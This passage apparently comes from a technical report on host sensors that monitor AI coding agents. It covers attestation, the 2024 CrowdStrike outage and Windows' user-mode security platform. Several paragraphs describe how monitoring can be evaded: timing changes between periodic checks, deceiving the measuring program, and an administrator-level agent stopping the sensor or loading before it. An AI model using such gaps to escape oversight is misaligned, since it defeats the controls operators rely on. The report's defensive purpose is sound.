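Some inexpensive measures make tampering with a sensor harder to hide. The sensor can send its records to another machine immediately, so that an intruder who arrives later can't rewrite them. That machine can raise an alarm if the records stop. Comparing the records with a network gateway's log can also reveal connections that the sensor should have reported. These measures are good at detecting a sensor that has stopped reporting, but they may miss one that leaves out a few events.

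The US National Security Agency is developing software that makes a sensor harder to alter. According to NSA's *Threat Model*, the project aims to protect a process and its eBPF programs from anything a privileged user could do to interrupt them, including stopping the process, tampering with its memory, changing its maps and deleting its programs. This protection depends on the kernel to enforce it, so an intruder who exploits a kernel flaw may be able to get around it. If root can't stop the sensor, an administrator may also struggle to stop it when it malfunctions.

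### Continuous attestation

Attestation lets another machine check whether the sensor and the kernel are still what the company installed. In a typical scheme, the checking server sends the monitored machine a random number. A measuring program hashes the running software, and a key stored in the hardware signs the hashes together with the number. The server then compares the hashes with the expected values. The random number proves that the answer is new, so an intruder can't resend one from before the break-in.

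Many systems run this check only when a machine starts. In July 2026, MITRE (2026), a non-profit US research organisation, published a draft framework for repeating the check while the machine runs, written with the University of Kansas and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The draft, version 0.9.6, is open for public comment. It includes a threat model and guidance on meeting existing security rules and using cloud providers' attestation services.

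Fuhriman says the framework sorts the evidence into three layers. The bottom layer covers the hardware, the middle layer covers the software the machine was supposed to load, and the top layer covers whether the running system, including its eBPF programs, still matches what the earlier checks approved. An eBPF sensor altered after it started would pass the checks in the lower two layers but fail those in the top one.

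Fuhriman is head of operations at Invary, which sells this kind of runtime check and helped write the framework, so he and his company benefit if customers adopt it. His argument that start-up checks can't detect later changes is still sound. But he gives no figures for how often intruders alter eBPF programs, how many alterations Invary's product catches, or how often it raises false alarms. MITRE's announcement has no test results either.

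Repeating the check also leaves gaps. If it runs every ten minutes, an intruder may have up to ten minutes before detection, and a change reversed before the next check may never show up. An intruder who controls the kernel may also try to deceive the measuring program, so that program needs protection from the kernel. Kernels and sensors change legitimately with each update, so somebody has to keep the list of expected values current or deal with false alarms.

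A sensor can pass every check and still miss an attack. The checks confirm that the sensor is running the code the company installed, but that code may have no probe for the operation an agent used. The checks also don't protect against a sensor built to collect too much, or a malicious update that the company approved and added to its list.

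## Sensor failures that stop the host, and the move out of the Windows kernel

If a sensor runs code in the kernel, an honest mistake in an update can stop every machine that receives it. Most of the sensors described so far run on Linux, but companies also run agents on Windows and can monitor them there with endpoint products, the security software they already install on laptops and servers to catch viruses and intruders. For example, Microsoft uses Defender for Endpoint to find agents on laptops, and CrowdStrike, which makes the Falcon sensor, also sells monitoring for Claude Code. These products have long run part of their code in the Windows kernel.

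On July 19, 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike Falcon update made more than 8 million Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage didn't involve AI agents, but a kernel sensor installed to watch one agent exposes everything else on the machine to the same kind of failure.

### How one file crashed the machines

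CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor's code and, between versions, by sending out files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. These files let Falcon recognise new kinds of attack without new code. The sensor's Content Interpreter compares the patterns with events on the machine, and in 2024 it did this inside Falcon's kernel driver.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature introduced in version 7.11 in February 2024. The feature looks for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information about each event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern accepted any value for item 21, so the interpreter never had to read it.

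CrowdStrike released a new pattern file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, as part of what CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) calls "regular operations". One pattern in the file required a particular value for item 21. On a machine that received it, the next named-pipe event led to a crash:

1. The driver gathered information about the event and built a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one piece of text.
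2. To check the new pattern, the interpreter tried to fetch item 21.
3. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the contents as another address.
4. It checked that this address wasn't zero, but not that the list had a 21st item.
5. The address led to no valid memory, so the attempt to read from it caused a fault.

A single comparison would have prevented the bad read:

`read item i only if i ≤ number of items in the list`

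When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows can end the program and carry on. A bad address in a kernel driver may mean that the system's own data is damaged, so Windows stops the whole machine. Falcon's driver couldn't catch the error itself either. CrowdStrike wrote in its crash report that this type of fault "cannot be protected by try-except", a common way for Windows programs to handle their own errors.

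Restarting didn't help because the faulty file was still on the disk. Falcon's driver loads early during start-up to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs. The next named-pipe event crashed the machine again, often before the sensor could download a corrected file, so IT staff had to repair many machines by hand. By July 29, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

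### Kernel code, weak checks and simultaneous release

The outage had three causes, and a remedy for any one of them would have made it much less serious.

| Cause | Remedy | Likely result in July 2024 with this remedy alone |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter ran in the kernel | Run it in user mode | Falcon stops working, but the machines keep running |
| CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch | Check the length of the list, and try each new file on test machines | No crash, or a crash only on test machines |
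| CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages | Send it to a small group first and wait | Most crashes occur in the first group |

CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the 12 automated test cases for the named-pipe feature, and the pattern in a later stress test, all accepted any value for item 21. A program called the Content Validator then checked the July file against the written definition, which listed 21 items, rather than against the code, which supplied 20, and approved it.

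Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests for drivers. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor for certification with the pattern files that exist at the time, so the tests for a version released in February could not have covered a file written in July. Customers therefore learn little from a driver's certification about the data it will read later.

CrowdStrike added the missing length check on July 25 and began testing every new set of patterns before release. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. New patterns now go to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, called rings. After each step, the company waits and checks for crashes, false alarms and slow machines. Customers also have more control over where and when they receive new patterns.

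If the first ring had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed and stopped the release, about 80,000 machines would have failed instead of more than 8 million. Staging suits this type of fault because the crash came at the next named-pipe event. A fault that appears only after two weeks, or only when a company runs its end-of-month accounts, could pass through every ring undetected.

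Waiting also gives attackers more time to use a new technique on the machines in the last ring. This may be a bigger problem for sensors that watch AI agents. Each harness needs its own detection rules and may change quickly, so vendors will probably have to send out new rules often. A company can reduce the risk by putting a few disposable agent machines in the earliest ring and its production servers in the last.

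Microsoft now requires security vendors in its partner programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative, to release updates in stages. Microsoft (2024) announced the policy four months after the outage. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) lists it among the programme's requirements, along with monitoring each release for problems and testing incident response plans. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told CRN (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*) that vendors that can't meet the requirements can't be partners and "don't get access to these systems".

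### How the Windows endpoint security platform works

Microsoft responded to the danger of kernel code with the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets a security product run in user mode, like an ordinary application, while Windows handles the work in the kernel. Selected vendors were due to receive an early version in July 2025, and Microsoft made it generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

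Suppose a company forbids its coding agents to read a folder of access keys. In the older design, the vendor's driver watches file access and refuses the agent's request. With the platform, the vendor's product uses Windows programming interfaces to specify which events it needs and what action to take. Windows detects the attempt to open a file in the folder, notifies the product and can block the attempt. If the product reads an invalid address while examining the event, it crashes and Windows keeps running.

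Microsoft's *What's next* names four areas that the first release covers:

- **File systems:** activity involving files and folders.
- **Processes:** the programs running on the machine.
- **Registry:** the database in which Windows and many applications keep their settings.
- **Object Manager:** the part of Windows that keeps track of resources, such as files and processes, while programs use them.

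File and process events are the most useful for watching agents, because they can show which programs an agent starts and which files those programs open. But like system calls on Linux, they don't show what the user asked for.

Windows also has recovery mechanisms for start-up problems caused by a product or one of its rules. Even a user-mode product could keep a machine from starting if one of its rules wrongly blocks a file Windows needs. The Italian technology site ilSoftware.it adds that a user-mode product can still freeze or slow the machine. However, Windows has a better chance of containing the fault when the product runs outside the kernel.

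A separate feature, quick machine recovery, lets Microsoft respond to large outages by sending a repair to machines that can't start. The repair arrives through the Windows Recovery Environment, a small system that runs when Windows itself won't. In 2025 Microsoft turned the feature on by default for home users but let administrators decide for the Pro and Enterprise editions. HotHardware's *Windows 11's New Preview Build Drops AI Focus For Practical Improvements* later reported that Microsoft was extending it to Pro machines outside a company's domain, its group of centrally managed computers. Companies with centrally managed laptops should therefore check whether they have turned it on.

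When a sensor running in user mode crashes, the machine and the agent keep running, but the sensor stops recording. The July 2024 crash, by contrast, stopped everything on the machine. A company that doesn't want agents to work unmonitored needs another control, such as a hook that refuses tool calls when the sensor isn't running.

### Vendors' schedules and the drivers that remain

Eight vendors have told Microsoft when their products will support the platform.

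| Vendor | Product | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | EDRF | First half of 2027 |
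| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

Few companies can therefore rely on the platform in 2026. Only two products are scheduled to support it this year, and one is Bitdefender's free antivirus. Bitdefender expects wider support across its products in early 2027.

These dates are for supporting the platform, not for removing kernel drivers. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have, which suggests that Falcon's driver will stay. If it does, a fault in the driver could still crash the machine, even if some of Falcon's other work moves to user mode. Customers should ask each vendor which kernel drivers its product will still load and what those drivers will do with data from updates.

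Windows still allows such drivers. Weston told CRN in 2025 that the platform was optional for now, and ilSoftware.it reports that the November release brought no general ban. Microsoft is instead tightening the rules for all drivers. In April 2026 it began introducing a stricter policy on which drivers Windows trusts by default. The policy starts in an evaluation mode and still accepts older drivers with a good reputation. heise online's *Microsoft wants to make Windows drivers more secure* describes new certification tests for security and resilience, and standard Windows drivers that can replace some of the vendors' own.

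Better certification may catch some faulty drivers before release. Unless the new tests also feed drivers malformed data, they would help less with a repeat of July 2024, when a certified driver crashed on a file that arrived after certification. CrowdStrike has begun to do this itself with fuzz testing, which feeds code many unusual inputs to see whether any cause a failure.

### Equal protection and dependence on Microsoft

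Microsoft expects the platform to make Windows more reliable while "maintaining the protection that customers depend on". The expectation about reliability follows from the design, because each security driver that a vendor removes is one fewer that can crash the kernel. Equal protection is harder to establish, because it depends on whether Windows supplies the events that vendors used to collect themselves, and supplies them quickly enough to block an action.

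CrowdStrike wrote in its 2024 analysis of the outage that "significant work remains" before a strong security product could run on Windows with no kernel driver at all. ESET said in 2025 that it was giving Microsoft detailed feedback to help prevent any loss of security or speed. Customers can't yet compare the old and new versions of most products, because the new ones haven't come out.

Elastic sells endpoint security but isn't among the eight vendors on Microsoft's schedule. In October 2026, before the platform's release, Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* used a kernel debugger, a tool for inspecting the operating system as it runs, to examine the platform's driver, `wesp.sys`, and found limits on what the platform could do at that stage.

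The November release still seems to have at least one important limit, because the four areas that Microsoft names don't include network connections. In the earlier example of the PDF server that steals a cloud key, the platform could report the server starting and the key file being opened. The report of the upload would have to come from another source, such as a different part of Windows, the vendor's own driver or the company's network gateway. A rule such as ContractWarden's `no_egress` would need both file and network events.

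A user-mode sensor starts later than a kernel driver, but the delay may matter less for monitoring agents than for catching malware. CrowdStrike loads its driver early to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs. A coding agent usually starts after somebody has logged in, when a user-mode sensor should already be running. But an agent with administrator rights might install something that starts before the sensor, or try to stop the sensor. Customers with such agents should ask how the vendor protects the sensor's process.

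The other objection is commercial, because Microsoft sells Defender and the platform makes its competitors depend on it for what they can detect. CrowdStrike, for example, built the named-pipe feature behind the 2024 outage into its own sensor to detect a new type of attack. A vendor without a driver can add something similar only if Windows already supplies the necessary events. Otherwise it has to ask Microsoft and wait, and the request shows Microsoft what its competitor is planning.

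Weston acknowledges the competition but argues that Microsoft benefits when other vendors succeed on Windows, and says full participation requires equal and transparent treatment. Microsoft's plan to move Defender to the same platform gives this some support, since Defender would then share at least some of the platform's limits. That support is weak while Defender's version is only a planned preview, and would be stronger if Microsoft committed to giving Defender no kernel access that other vendors lack. John Snyder of Net Friends, a Microsoft reseller, told CRN he could see less need for other companies' endpoint products if Microsoft's own tools became powerful enough.

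Sharing one component also concentrates the technical risk, because a fault in `wesp.sys` could affect customers of every vendor that uses the platform, while the fault in Falcon's driver crashed only machines with Falcon. But Microsoft can test one shared driver more thoroughly than eight companies can test their own, and vendors' updates no longer need to reach code in the kernel. The move probably improves reliability overall, as long as Microsoft releases changes to its own driver in stages too.

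The platform addresses only one of the three causes of the 2024 outage, kernel execution. It does not stop a vendor from writing a faulty pattern file, approving it with a faulty validator and sending it to every customer at once, though the security product should now fail without taking down the computer. Microsoft requires staged release separately, through the rules of its partner programme, and the quality of the checks still depends mainly on the vendor.

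### The same mistake in an eBPF sensor

On Linux, an eBPF sensor's kernel code has to pass the verifier before it runs. Suppose an eBPF program takes an item number from a data file and uses it to read from a list of 20 addresses. The verifier has to establish that the read will stay inside the list, so it rejects the program if the code doesn't check the number first.

If CrowdStrike had written its interpreter this way, its developers would probably have found the error on their own machines in February, even if nobody had thought to test for it. The program could not have run until they added the length check. With that check in place, the July file's reference to a missing item would have made the comparison fail without crashing the machine.

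Linux machines with Falcon escaped the outage because, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Falcon doesn't use the faulty file on Linux or macOS, so their escape isn't evidence about eBPF. A Linux sensor built as a traditional kernel module isn't checked by the verifier and can crash the machine much as a Windows driver can. An eBPF sensor is less likely to crash the kernel, but it isn't certain to leave it intact, because the verifier has flaws of its own, as the STAR Labs audit found.

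A Linux vendor can also attach an eBPF probe to a new kind of event without waiting for the operating system's developers to add it to an approved list, while a Windows vendor that has given up its driver has to wait. But the Windows design keeps the vendor's code out of the kernel altogether, so its safety doesn't depend on a checker assessing every program correctly.

Neither design checks whether a rule is sensible. The verifier would accept a program that blocked every attempt to open a file, provided the program used memory correctly, and a user-mode product on Windows could request an equally damaging block. Vendors on both systems therefore still need to test each new rule on a small number of machines before sending it to the rest.
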